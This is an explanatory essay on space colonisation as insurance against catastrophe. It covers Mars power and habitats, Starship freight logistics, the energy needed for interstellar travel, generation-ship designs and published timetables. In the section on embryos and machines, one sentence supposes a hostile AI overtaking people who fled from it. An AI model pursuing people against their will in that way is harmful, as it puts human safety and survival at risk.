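A 19.5-megawatt power station would be small on Earth, but nothing like it has ever worked on another world. NASA has tested a kilowatt-class reactor on the ground and has asked industry for a lunar one of at least 100 kilowatts. The town would need 195 reactors of 100 kilowatts, and about nine hectares of radiators to get rid of the waste heat. Alternatively, 11 hectares of solar panels with 30% efficiency would supply enough power on Mars if the Sun were always directly overhead, but night, low sun and dust would multiply that area several times. In 2018, a planet-wide dust storm ended the mission of the solar-powered rover Opportunity.

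Turyshev also examines a much smaller step, a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes a year of a product that nobody's life depends on. With the plant, deliveries from Earth over ten years would fall from 1,000 tonnes to 419 tonnes. That total includes 123 tonnes of machinery, 150 tonnes of finished products while the plant spends three years working up to full output, 85 tonnes of ingredients, and 61 tonnes of parts and other support. If reaching full output takes eight years, the total rises to 644 tonnes.

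This is a large saving, but it does not make the colony independent. At full output the plant meets all the demand for its product, so an advocate could fairly call it 100% local production. But it still needs 16 tonnes of imports a year and cannot run without them.

Automated factories could also produce much less than their designers expect. An earlier study of robotic industry proposed a starter set weighing under 8 tonnes, whose eight printers would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. Turyshev recalculated the output assuming slower printing, less sunlight and a fifth of the parts failing inspection, and got 2.2 tonnes a year.

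### Air, water and food in sealed habitats

Several groups have sealed people inside buildings on Earth to see how much of their air, water and food they could renew. The table adds the International Space Station for comparison.

| Habitat | Crew and duration | What the habitat renewed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia | 3 people for 6 months, 1972–73 | Nearly all the air and water, about half the food | The rest of the food |
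| Biosphere 2, Arizona | 8 people for 2 years, 1991–93 | Water and about 80% of the food | Enough oxygen |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 8 people in alternating teams of 4, for 370 days, 2017–18 | All the oxygen and the water people used, 98.2% of materials overall | Its own power and equipment |
| International Space Station | Usually 7 people, occupied since 2000 | About 98% of the water, under half the oxygen | All of its food and spare parts |

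Biosphere 2 was the largest and went most visibly wrong. Over 16 months the oxygen in its air fell from 21% to about 14%, leaving as little to breathe as on a high mountain, and managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the bare concrete absorbed much of it first. None of the designers had foreseen this, and a colony could make a similar mistake with nobody outside to supply more oxygen.

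Lunar Palace 1 did much better, reaching 98.2% over a year. But that figure covers materials such as air, water and food, and leaves out the lamps, pumps and sensors that kept them moving. All three sealed buildings got their power and equipment from the economy outside. They are evidence that a small crew can renew most of its air, water and food for a year or two when an industrial country supplies the machines.

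Growing food takes by far the most power. Turyshev allows 50 square metres of crops per person, or five hectares for the town. The lamps over one person's crops use 6,670 watts, while a diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day supplies 121 watts, less than 2% of the electricity used. Growing crops in sunlight would save power, but Martian sunlight is weak, and a greenhouse roof thin enough to let it in would give farm workers little protection from radiation.

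Martian soil is also poor for growing crops. The Phoenix lander found that it contained around half a per cent perchlorate, a salt that is toxic to people and stunts some crops. Settlers could remove the perchlorate by baking the soil at 470°C, or by washing it with 15 tonnes of water per tonne of soil and then cleaning the water. It would probably be simpler to grow the first crops without soil, in water with added nutrients.

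A colony would have to replace any nutrients it failed to recycle. A thousand people consume about 365 kilograms of phosphorus a year in their food. A farm that recovered 99% of this would need another 3.65 kilograms each year, in a form that plants can use. A small store would last for generations, so phosphorus is a much easier problem than medicines.

In a 2019 study, the planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt modelled how a Martian settlement of a million people could come to feed itself on plants, insects and cultured meat. The crops would cover 50 square kilometres. Gottlieb cites the study for a lower bound of one hundred years to reach self-sufficiency in food. Even then, the settlement would still depend on others for other goods, including the lamps needed to grow its crops.

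### Raw materials on the Moon, Mars and asteroids

Rock is plentiful everywhere, and most of it contains oxygen, silicon and useful metals. Carbon, nitrogen and water are harder to find, and people, crops and plastics all need them.

| | Moon | Mars | Carbon-rich asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | About 0.01% of the soil, plus some frozen gases at the poles | 95% of the air is carbon dioxide | A few per cent of the rock |
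| Nitrogen | About 0.01% of the soil, plus some ammonia at the poles | 2.6% of the air | About 0.2% of the rock |
| Water | Ice in dark craters near the poles | Ice at the poles and under the ground elsewhere | Up to about a tenth of the rock, bound in clay |
| Sunlight | As strong as at Earth, with nights two weeks long | 43% as strong | Constant in free space, but a seventh as strong in the middle of the asteroid belt |

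The differences between locations are clearest for nitrogen. The air in the town's homes would contain about 91 tonnes of it, and Turyshev estimates that leaks and airlocks would lose 5 tonnes a year. A plant on Mars could replace this by drawing in 0.8 cubic metres of air a second, which ordinary industrial fans and filters could handle. Extracting the same amount would require at least 2,500 tonnes of rock a year from a carbon-rich asteroid, or at least 50,000 tonnes of ordinary lunar soil. A lunar colony would therefore have to depend on polar deposits that nobody has yet mined.

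The work needed to extract water also depends on how much ice the soil contains. To get 100 tonnes of water a year from soil that is 5% ice, a colony has to dig up 2,500 tonnes of soil. If the soil is only 1% ice, it has to dig up 12,500 tonnes and use three times as much energy per kilogram of water.

Power is the Moon's other weakness. Supplying 10 megawatts through a two-week night would take about 13,400 tonnes of batteries, nearly half the weight of all the equipment in Turyshev's town. Nuclear reactors would remove the need for these batteries, and a site on a polar ridge that is sunlit most of the year would remove most of it.

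Mars therefore has the best materials for a colony that has to live without Earth. It is also the site of the only successful test of making oxygen from local air, in which the MOXIE experiment aboard the Perseverance rover produced up to 12 grams an hour. A thousand people breathe 35 kilograms an hour, about 2,900 times as much, but if they recycled 98% of it they would have to make only 0.7 kilograms an hour. The Moon is a better place to practise because a replacement part can arrive in three days.

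### Getting the freight there

A rocket moves by throwing propellant backwards, and it has to carry the propellant it will use later. This gives the rocket equation:

m₀ ÷ m_f = e^(Δv ÷ v_e)

Here m₀ is the mass at the start, m_f is the mass when the engines stop, Δv is the change in speed and v_e is the speed of the exhaust. Since Δv is in the exponent, adding to it multiplies the starting mass. With the best hydrogen engines, a change of 10 kilometres a second, a little more than it takes to reach low orbit from the ground, needs a starting mass 9.6 times the final mass. Electric engines expel exhaust much faster, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4, but their thrust is tiny. At one megawatt, Turyshev gets 44 newtons, about the weight of 4.5 kilograms on Earth. Electric engines could move cargo slowly between orbits but not lift it off the ground.

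Most Mars plans assume SpaceX's Starship, a two-stage rocket. Its upper stage, also called Starship, uses nearly all its propellant to reach orbit, so it has to refuel there from tanker Starships before going any further. Leaving low orbit for Mars on the least-fuel route takes a change in speed of about 3.6 kilometres a second. The Martian air does most of the braking on arrival, and a final landing burn might bring the total to 4.4. With an exhaust speed of 3.65 kilometres a second, the ship must leave orbit weighing about 3.3 times as much as it would without propellant. If the empty ship weighs 150 tonnes and carries 100 tonnes of cargo, it needs nearly 600 tonnes of propellant, or six tankers with 100 tonnes each. By this rough calculation, one cargo takes seven launches, provided no propellant boils away while the ship waits.

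Estimates for the Moon are higher and much less certain. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, reports that Musk expects six or eight launches for one landing, while Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety panel, suggested it could take as many as 22.

Starship has made rapid progress this autumn. It reached orbit on 28 September 2026 (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026), after 13 flights that deliberately stopped short of orbit, although one of the ship's six engines shut down on the way up. The ship released 26 Starlink satellites weighing roughly two tonnes each, or about 50 tonnes in total. A second orbital flight on 13 November carried 26 more, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The ship returned the next day after 14 orbits, and two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it.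 Smith's *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (2026) calls this the first time a spacecraft has returned from orbit and been caught where it lifted off. The booster missed its catch and was lost in the Gulf of Mexico.

SpaceX has therefore shown that Starship can carry a large load to orbit and come back in one piece. It has not yet flown a recovered ship to orbit a second time or refuelled a ship in orbit. Spacecraft have passed ordinary propellants to one another since 1978, but Starship burns methane and oxygen that must stay extremely cold. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that by August Starship had moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but SpaceX had not yet tried to pump any from one ship to another. According to Greenwood's article, large-scale refuelling had still not been demonstrated in mid-November. Starship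 would also have to land on Mars, where the heaviest machine ever to land safely is a rover of about one tonne.

Economical departure dates for Mars are 26 months apart, so one failed delivery would leave the colony 52 months between shipments. Turyshev calculates that importing all the equipment for his town, with two years of food and the first air, would take 1,529 landings of 20 tonnes each. At 100 per departure date, the last would leave more than 32 years after the first. If the town made 90% of its equipment, it would need 179 landings, which would fit into two departure dates.

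Some cargoes are also essential. If a town depends on 20 separate deliveries, each 99% likely to arrive, the chance that all of them will arrive is only 82%. It would be sensible to send two of each essential item and check that they work before the people leave Earth.

### The energy for a million tonnes

A million tonnes would equip about 33,000 people at 30 tonnes each. Lifting one kilogram completely out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, about the energy in two litres of petrol. For a million tonnes the minimum is 6.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 0.01% of the roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules the world uses in a year.

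Real rockets need far more energy, because most of it goes into moving propellant and the rocket itself. A Starship launch burns roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, including about 1,100 tonnes of methane, to carry a design payload of about 100 tonnes. Burning the methane releases 5.5 × 10¹³ joules. The table shows what sending a million tonnes in 10,000 cargoes would require.

| | Launches | Energy in the methane (joules) | Share of one year's world energy use |
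|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal minimum to escape Earth | – | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01% |
| To low orbit only | 10,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.09% |
| To Mars, 7 launches per cargo | 70,000 | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.6% |
| To Mars, 22 launches per cargo | 220,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2% |

Chilling and separating the oxygen would add about a tenth. Earth could still easily supply the energy, because the total is between 0.6% and a little over 2% of a single year's energy and builders would spread it over decades.

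The number of launches is a much harder problem. Sending the million tonnes over ten departure windows, or about 20 years, would take roughly ten launches a day if each cargo needs seven launches, and about 30 a day if each needs 22. The world now makes a few hundred orbital launches a year. In each window, a thousand loaded ships would have to leave for Mars within a few weeks.

Bringing the ships back would use energy on Mars, where it is scarce. Settlers could make methane and oxygen from carbon dioxide and water, at a theoretical minimum of 2.84 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If each of the thousand ships needed 1,000 tonnes for the trip home, the fuel plant would need at least 150 megawatts continuously for all 26 months. That is nearly eight times the power of Turyshev's town, and a real plant would use considerably more.

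Musk's city of a million people would need an enormous amount of freight unless it made most of its equipment locally. Turyshev considers a case in which the city grows steadily over a century and imports everything. In the last year it would need 1.8 million tonnes, or 18,100 landings of 100 tonnes each, mostly to replace worn-out equipment. At seven launches per landing, this is about 350 launches a day. Delivering the first set of equipment would cost $3 trillion at $100 a kilogram and $30 trillion at $1,000. Carrying the passengers would take only 100 flights a year.

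Freight limits how fast a colony can grow while it depends on Earth, and only local industry can remove that limit. Local industry also determines whether the colony can survive a collapse on Earth. If launches were free and unlimited, people could build a comfortable city on Mars within decades, but it would still fail some years after the last ship, when it ran out of a part it couldn't make. More reactors wouldn't prevent this unless the colony could also build reactors. Within the solar system, the binding limit is therefore industry, especially the ability to make light, complicated products, which are the hardest to make even though they are the easiest to ship.

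## Would people have to reach other stars?

People would not have to reach other stars to close the window of peril, which ends once a single colony can live without Earth. That colony could be on Mars. Other stars matter afterwards, because every settlement in the solar system would orbit the same Sun and lie within a few years' flight of the others. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light years away, about 100,000 times as far as Mars at its most distant.

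### Dangers that only distance removes

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, the 2014 paper that called a colony a lifeboat, the astronomer Jason Wright and his colleagues describe how protection increases as a species spreads farther. One self-sufficient colony protects the species against disasters on a single planet. A settlement around a nearby star also protects against war between planets and catastrophes involving the Sun. Only settlement across much of the Galaxy protects against exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts. An exploding star would have to be within a few dozen light years to do Earth serious harm, and it would then usually be about as close to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

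Distance between stars is a good defence against war because few conflicts last as long as the journey would take. A fleet travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need 424 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

The Sun is slowly brightening, and according to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026), the heat will kill everything on Earth's surface in about a billion years. Even then, people might not have to leave. Harry proposes a giant sunshade and an artificial sun, powered by fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere. Carrying ten billion people to another star at 10% of light speed would take about 10³¹ joules, enough to run the artificial sun for nearly two million years. The engineering is purely speculative, but no decision is needed this millennium.

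Colonists around another star would still face some of the same dangers. Hostile software can be sent by radio, which can take 21 minutes to reach Mars and takes 4.24 years to reach Proxima. The settlers could also destroy themselves. Harry points out that, whether or not it leaves, a civilisation can last for such periods only if its yearly chance of self-destruction is close to zero.

### Founding colonies faster than they die

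Wright and colleagues accept that colonies will sometimes die out. They argue that the species will still last if colonies typically survive longer than it takes them to launch a successful colony ship.

A standard result in probability makes this more exact. Suppose each colony founds new ones at an average rate b and dies at an average rate d, independently of the others. If b is no greater than d, the whole line is certain to die out eventually. If b is greater, the chance that a line starting from n colonies dies out is

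(d ÷ b)ⁿ

If each colony on average lasts 3,000 years and founds a new one every 1,000 years, there is a one-in-three chance that all of them will eventually die out when starting from a single colony. Starting from five lowers that chance to 0.4%.

This formula assumes that there is always somewhere new to settle. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, dropped that assumption. In their model, X is the share of suitable star systems that people (or aliens) have settled, T_l is the average time between launches, and T_s is how long a settlement lasts:

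dX/dt = X(1 − X) ÷ T_l − X ÷ T_s

The first term shrinks as empty systems run out, and the share of suitable systems that are settled levels off at 1 − T_l ÷ T_s, where T_l is the time between a settlement's launches and T_s is how long the settlement lasts. Settlements that launch every 100,000 years and last 400,000 will therefore fill three-quarters of the suitable systems. At that point, each settlement founds an average of one replacement before it dies. If settlements die before they can launch, the share falls to zero.

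The model also allows for the possibility that habitable worlds are rare. This is called the "Aurora effect", after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which settlers reach a planet that looks habitable but cannot live on it. If ships can travel 10 light years, a typical star near the Sun has about ten others within reach. If only 3% of systems are suitable, three-quarters of settlements have none within reach. On the model's figures, they would wait roughly 460,000 years for the stars' motion to bring one into range.

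Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also simulated 10,000 moving star systems, and colonies did better than the equation predicts. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but took 210,000 years to launch a ship, so by the equation all of them should have disappeared. Some survived in clusters because neighbours kept resettling one another. A settlement in this model also "dies" when its people stop launching ships, so an empty galaxy in the model doesn't necessarily mean that everyone is dead.

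The 2019 model therefore supports the founding-rate argument, but only if colonies are close together or very long-lived. A civilisation may also not survive long enough to found its first colony. At Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk, about 0.18% a year, a civilisation lasts 550 years on average, so it would need to found a successful colony at least that often. Wright's group assumed one launch every 10,000 years, to show that even slow settlers would fill the Galaxy within a billion years. At Ord's rate, the chance of surviving until the first launch is less than one in 50 million. The argument fits a species that has already reduced its risk. It applies equally to habitats among the asteroids, which people could found far more often, as long as no single disaster could destroy them all.

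### Energy and travel time

A ship's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. At 1% of light speed, this is 4.5 million megajoules per kilogram, about 70,000 times the minimum needed for a kilogram to escape Earth's gravity.

A ship of 100,000 tonnes could hold about 500 people, judging by Turyshev's figures for a town on Mars of 30 tonnes of equipment and 157 tonnes of shielding per resident. The table compares the ship's energy needs with present world supply, which the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) a year. The last column is for a rocket that carries its own propellant and stops at its destination, with exhaust leaving at 3% of light speed, a plausible figure for an advanced nuclear engine.

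| Cruising speed | Time to Proxima | Energy of the moving ship | In years of world energy supply | With a rocket that also brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 424 years | 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules | 0.75 | 6 years |
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 4.5 × 10²² joules | 75 | 5,300 years |

The fast rocket does so badly because its total change in speed is nearly seven times its exhaust speed. The rocket equation implies that it would have to weigh almost 800 times as much at departure as on arrival, while the slow rocket would have to weigh only twice as much.

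Almost all of the energy would go into accelerating the ship. Supplying 1,000 people with light, air and food for 424 years would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ joules, less than a thousandth of the energy needed to bring the ship up to speed. For comparison, the space probe Voyager 1 travels at about 0.006% of light speed and would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima.

### Millis's dates

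In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (2011), Marc Millis, a former NASA propulsion researcher, tried to estimate when the world could supply this much energy. He used the Space Shuttle as his baseline. In 1985, the peak year for this measure, Shuttle launches used 1.3 millionths of all the energy the United States consumed. Millis assumed that the whole world would one day give the same share to an interstellar mission, and that world energy production would keep growing by 1.89% a year, its average from 1980 to 2007. On these assumptions, a mission becomes possible when that share of one year's energy is enough to launch it.

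The ranges in the table come from raising and lowering the growth rate by one standard deviation, to 3.62% and 0.16%.

| Mission | With perfectly efficient propulsion | With an advanced rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Colony ship for 500 people, 25,000 tonnes | 2196 (2106–4220) | 2482 (2257–7571) |
| 10-tonne probe, results from Alpha Centauri in 75 years | 2463 (2247–7343) | 2566 (2301–8551) |

A colony ship carrying 500 people could leave before a small probe because the ship isn't going anywhere in particular. Millis gives it just enough speed to escape the Sun, 42 kilometres a second, and it would slow down all the way out. It would take about ten million years to get as far as Proxima.

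The dates depend heavily on the share of energy assumed to go to spaceflight, which Millis bases on the Shuttle's maximum share. Using the Shuttle's average share for 1981 to 2007 instead delays every mission by 46 years, while a share ten times larger than the maximum brings them all forward by 123 years. Launching the colony ship takes only 2.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 0.004% of the energy the world now uses in a year, so the date of 2196 is in effect a forecast of how much energy people will choose to devote to spaceflight. A thousand Starship launches a year would already use about 70 times Millis's share.

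Millis also thought that saving up energy over several years would change the dates by only a few years. By his formula, saving for ten years brings them forward by 123 years, the same as a tenfold increase in the share of energy. Slower growth in energy use would push the dates back. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports growth of 1.3% in 2025, after 2% the year before. If the lower rate continued, Millis's first colony ship would be delayed to about 2285.

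The same method gives a departure around 2720 for the 100,000-tonne ship at 1% of light speed. Millis notes that Freeman Dyson, using economic growth in 1968, and Brice Cassenti, using vehicle speeds in 1982, also put the first interstellar missions two centuries away. But Dyson made his estimate 42 years before Millis, so their predicted dates are about four decades apart and the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds.

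### Why leave first and arrive second?

If ships keep improving, a later crew may overtake an earlier one and have the colony running by the time the earlier crew arrives. Millis calls this "incessant obsolescence". The physicist Andrew Kennedy showed that there is still a best time to leave, so the prospect of faster ships is not a reason to wait forever.

Suppose the top speed of ships rises by 1% a year, which is roughly what Millis's energy growth would allow, since energy rises with the square of speed. A crew that leaves now at 1% of light speed arrives in 424 years. A crew that waits 144 years can travel over four times as fast, so its trip takes about 100 years and it arrives 180 years before the first. Waiting any longer would delay arrival, because each extra year would shorten the trip by less than a year.

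Being overtaken by a later ship matters much less if the purpose is survival. Millis himself says that for a colony ship meant to keep humanity going, the important date is departure. Waiting is also risky. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one during the 144-year wait is 25%.

### World ships

A trip of 424 years lasts about 17 generations, so the ship also has to be a town. *World ships*, the 2020 paper that suggested villages of 1,000, compares the main designs for such a ship. All the designs in the table below use nuclear fusion for propulsion, and no fusion engine has ever flown. The last row shows a newer design that won a competition in 2025.

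| Design | People | Mass without propellant (tonnes) | Propellant (tonnes) | Speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzmann starship | 20,000–200,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 0.9 |
| Stacked rings | 100,000 | 10 million | 50 million | 1 |
| "Dry" world ship | 250,000 | 200 billion | 820 billion | 0.5 |
| "Wet" world ship, with a sea | 250,000 | 2.2 trillion | 9 trillion | 0.5 |
| Chrysalis | 500–1,500 | 2.4 billion in total | included | 1 |

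The designs differ enormously in mass per person because some reproduce a city and others a countryside. *World ships* gives the Enzmann ship 150 tonnes per person at departure and 15 on arrival, after its population has grown tenfold, though the mass listed in the table yields only a tenth of those figures. The wet world ship has nearly nine million tonnes per person.

The starship design Chrysalis won the Project Hyperion competition, which the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a British non-profit, ran for teams of architects, engineers and social scientists. Teams had to design a ship that could keep about 1,000 people alive on a 250-year voyage, with gravity from rotation and a way of passing on knowledge (Initiative for Interstellar Studies, *Project Hyperion*, 2025). Fifty teams entered, for prizes totalling $10,000. The organisers wanted ideas about the ship and its people more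 than about engines (Davies, *Project Hyperion Competition Results*, 2025).

The Italian team behind Chrysalis designed a cylinder 58 kilometres long and 6 kilometres across, with nested shells for farms, parks, homes and stores. Universe Today's *The Winners of the Project Hyperion Generation Ship Competition have been Announced* reports that it would accelerate at a tenth of Earth's gravity for a year, then cruise to the planet Proxima b in at least 400 years. These figures are inconsistent. A year at that acceleration would bring the ship to about 10% of light speed, and it would arrive within half a century. A 400-year voyage implies a cruising speed of about 1% of light speed, which the ship would reach in five weeks. That voyage would also exceed the competition's 250-year target. If most of the design's 2.4 billion tonnes were ship rather than fuel, getting it to 1% of light speed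 would take about as much energy as the world now uses in 18,000 years.

The runner-up, WFP Extreme, from Kraków, has two rings 500 metres across that spin in opposite directions to provide gravity. The third-placed team put two rotating rings inside a hollowed-out asteroid, whose rock would block radiation and dust. A ship would need some such shield, because at 1% of light speed a one-gram pebble hits with the energy of a tonne of TNT.

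The hardest engineering problem may be repairs. *World ships* cites a reliability model in which a ship must replace a part every 20 seconds to have an 85% chance of working throughout its voyage. For a 99.99% chance, it must replace three parts a second, or about 40 billion on the way to Proxima. People could not find and fix faults at that rate, so the ship would need an automated repair system run by advanced AI. It would also have to make new parts from old ones, since there is nothing to mine between the stars. If a Martian colony lost a tenth of its metal every century, it could mine more, but a ship could not replace what it lost.

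*World ships* puts the cost of a world ship at about $10¹⁶, nearly a hundred times current annual world output. If builders could spend 1% of world output, they could afford it before 2300 with fast economic growth, or between 2500 and 3000 with growth of 2% a year. An economy of that size would have to do much of its manufacturing in space.

### People born on the way

The first generation can volunteer and the last will see a new planet, but the fifteen or so generations in between would do neither. *World ships* plays down the problem, arguing that people born aboard would regard the ship as home and live ordinary small-town lives.

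That is a plausible prediction about how they would feel, but it does not settle whether their ancestors had the right to put them there. Nobody chooses where to be born, including a child on Mars, but a ship restricts its people more than almost any place on Earth. They would have to keep their numbers within narrow limits, and they could not turn back, because a ship carries propellant for only one stop. To go home, it would have to stop, speed up again and stop a second time, which is three times the change in speed that its builders planned for.

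The Chrysalis team hoped to prevent conflict by preparing the crew before launch. Three or four generations would live in sealed habitats in Antarctica, where supervisors could select for the right characteristics and a shared artificial language could become a natural one. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025), a generally admiring review, says that these ideas "almost seem totalitarian" and doubts that people would spend their lives in Antarctica so that their great-grandchildren could board the ship. One reader of the review, who had loved serving on a warship in a combat zone for over a year, said they would have mutinied immediately if told they had to stay for life.

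Another reader thought the ship need not be so isolated, because Earth could keep sending it news, films and books by radio. These broadcasts would also help the crew preserve knowledge, since nobody knows how many people it takes to keep every essential skill alive for 400 years. But they would stop if Earth collapsed, which is the case the ship is supposed to insure against.

### Embryos and machines

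A ship with no awake passengers would avoid many of these problems. *World ships* compares the world ship with the alternatives on seven criteria and ranks it last on mass, travel time, cost and energy. A sleeper ship would carry people in hibernation, but when the paper appeared, doctors had kept patients in that kind of suspended state for less than an hour. A seed ship would carry frozen embryos.

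*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a "Founder" probe that would travel ahead and build a habitat from local materials. Colonists could follow once it was ready, or the probe could bring embryos and raise them itself. The embryo option would require three things nobody has: an artificial womb that works from conception to birth, embryos that can survive four centuries of cosmic radiation, and machines fit to bring up children who have never met an adult. It would also make the question of consent worse, because the first generation would have no human parents.

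Sending only machines would be much easier. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimated that a probe with the computing power of a human brain might weigh about 260 tonnes, using hardware he expected in the 2050s. The energy needed to accelerate a 100,000-tonne ship to 1% of light speed would accelerate this probe to nearly 20%, fast enough to reach Proxima in about 22 years. The probe could then prepare a home for settlers long before they arrived. But a hostile AI could also travel this fast and overtake people who had fled from it, so distance would offer them little protection from it, even though it would help against human enemies.

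### Could people leave in time?

On these estimates, the first world ship would become affordable between 2300 and 3000, and its voyage would take another four centuries. Civilisation has a 58% chance of reaching 2300 without a catastrophe if the annual risk is 0.2%, and about a 6% chance if it is 1%.

The ship would be useful even before it arrived, because its people would be safe from a collapse on Earth from the day they left. But they would be just as self-sufficient if they stayed in orbit around the Sun, where they could mine asteroids and use sunlight for power. *World ships* also recommends testing the technology in the solar system for as long as the voyage would last. If a habitat passed a 400-year test, it would have closed the window of peril at the start of the test, 400 years before its crew left for another star.

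All these dates depend on industry growing about as fast as it has in the past. Harry imagines mining robots that copy themselves and double in number every year. With such machines, energy production in space could grow thirtyfold in five years, and Millis's two centuries would shrink to almost nothing. No one has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. If someone did, the first ships might leave much sooner, but their designers would still need a generation to find out whether children grow up healthy in a rotating habitat under cosmic radiation.

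## When could a colony manage without Earth?

A date for "colonising Mars" may refer to the first landing, the start of permanent residence, or the readiness date, when the settlement no longer needs Earth. The window of peril closes only at the readiness date, but almost every published date is for the first landing or the start of permanent residence.

The gaps between these events can be very long, as the places people have already reached show.

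| Place | First visit | People there continuously since | Self-sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Pole | 1911 | 1956 | No |
| Earth orbit | 1961 | 2000 | No |
| Moon | 1969 | Not yet | No |

Nobody has seriously tried to make the South Pole or a space station independent, so we can't use the table to estimate how fast a determined effort would progress. But the table is a good reason not to assume that a colony would become independent soon after landing.

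### A model built on transistors and space probes

The best-known attempt to calculate dates comes from Jiang, Rosen and Fahy (2021), in *Avoiding the “Great Filter”*. They begin with computing power, because they think it limits how far and how ambitiously people can explore. If T is the number of years since 1957, when the first satellite flew, the number of transistors on a leading chip is

C = 15.7 × e^(0.348T)

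This doubles every two years. The distance to the farthest target of a robotic flyby grew almost as fast. In astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun, it is

D = 0.0485 × e^(0.313T)

Jiang and colleagues combine the two equations to remove T, which gives the computing power that goes with a mission to any distance:

C = 457 × D^1.113

They then need to get from robots to people. The first probe flew past the Moon in 1959 and the first crew landed ten years later. For Mars, the first successful flyby left in 1964, and they assume that the first crew to land will leave in 2038, a gap of 74 years. They draw a logarithmic curve through these two points:

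Gap in years = 12.8 × ln(D) + 86.5

Jupiter, for example, is 4.2 AU away at its closest. For that distance, the equation gives a launch date of 1971 for the first flyby, and Pioneer 10 actually left in 1972. With a gap of 105 years between the first flyby launch and the first crewed launch, a crew would leave for Jupiter's moons around 2076.

The same method puts the first crewed launch to the asteroid belt in the mid-2060s, to Saturn's moons in the mid-2080s and to Proxima Centauri in the mid-2200s. A crew could leave for a point halfway to the centre of the Galaxy by the late 24th century. These are the earliest possible launch dates and do not include travel time.

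### Problems with the model

Transistor counts have no effect on the dates. The growth curves for distance and transistor count both depend on the year, so converting a distance into a transistor count and then into a year gives the same answer as the distance curve alone. Jiang and colleagues report that a simple extrapolation of past missions would send a crew to Proxima in 2080, and that allowing for computing power delays this by 174 years. But their equations give both dates without transistor counts. The distance curve has a robotic probe leaving for Proxima in 2007. Adding the 74-year gap between probe and crew for Mars gives about 2080, and adding the 247-year gap from the logarithmic curve gives about 2254.

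No probe left for Proxima in 2007. The distance trend is based on only five missions, all from the first two decades of the Space Age, and it broke down soon afterwards. For 2006 it predicts a flyby target about 219,000 AU away. The farthest object visited by a probe launched that year is Arrokoth, a small icy body beyond Pluto, about 43 AU from the Sun.

The transistor trend is based on more data (24 chips from 1971 to 2017), but it can't continue for centuries either. If it did, a chip in 2254 would have about 10⁴⁶ transistors. Even if each transistor were a single silicon atom, the chip would weigh nearly two-thirds as much as the asteroid Ceres.

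The curve for crewed landings is even weaker because it has only two points, one of them a guess. Jiang and colleagues admit that any curve can fit so little data, and they choose a logarithmic one because technologies tend to improve quickly at first and then slow down. A power law through the same two points would delay the first crew to Jupiter until about 2166, and a straight line until about 2700. Even with the logarithmic curve, each year's delay in reaching Mars delays arrival at Jupiter by a year and a half and at Proxima by nearly four years. According to a 2003 NASA study they cite, a crew could leave for Callisto, one of Jupiter's moons, by the mid-2040s.

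Jiang and colleagues' model does not cover what happens after the first landing on each world, which is its most serious omission if colonies are meant as insurance against collapse. They assume that once NASA has a base near the Moon's south pole, ships carrying colonists can follow soon after each first landing. They expect at least the beginnings of a self-sustaining Martian colony well before 2100, but they describe this as speculation, and the model has no equation for it. They call the model a starting point and suggest adding money, politics and public support.

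Two of them later wrote a book, *Avoiding the great filter* (Jiang and Rosen, 2025), which combines care for Earth with expansion to other planets. Neither the publisher's description nor a favourable review in The US Review mentions a new timetable.

### SpaceX's dates

SpaceX has the most ambitious schedule, and it has slipped many times. In 2011 Musk said he would put a person on Mars in ten years at best and in 15 to 20 at worst. By 2017 he was aiming for 2024, a date Futurism notes he missed. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) describes a later plan to send five uncrewed Starships in 2026 and the first crew in 2028. In July 2026 Musk said the first people could leave in about five years, or around 2031, which is the latest date in his 2011 estimate.

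The target date for the first crew has slipped by seven years in the nine years since 2017. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the first crew will leave in more than 22 years, around 2049, instead of in five. This estimate uses only two dates, so it deserves little more trust than Jiang's curve, but it is a good reason not to plan around 2031.

SpaceX's lunar work is also late. In 2021 NASA gave the company a $2.9 billion contract to land astronauts on the Moon, with a target of 2024. NASA now hopes the landing will happen in early 2028. SpacePolicyOnline attributes part of the delay to Starship being well behind schedule.

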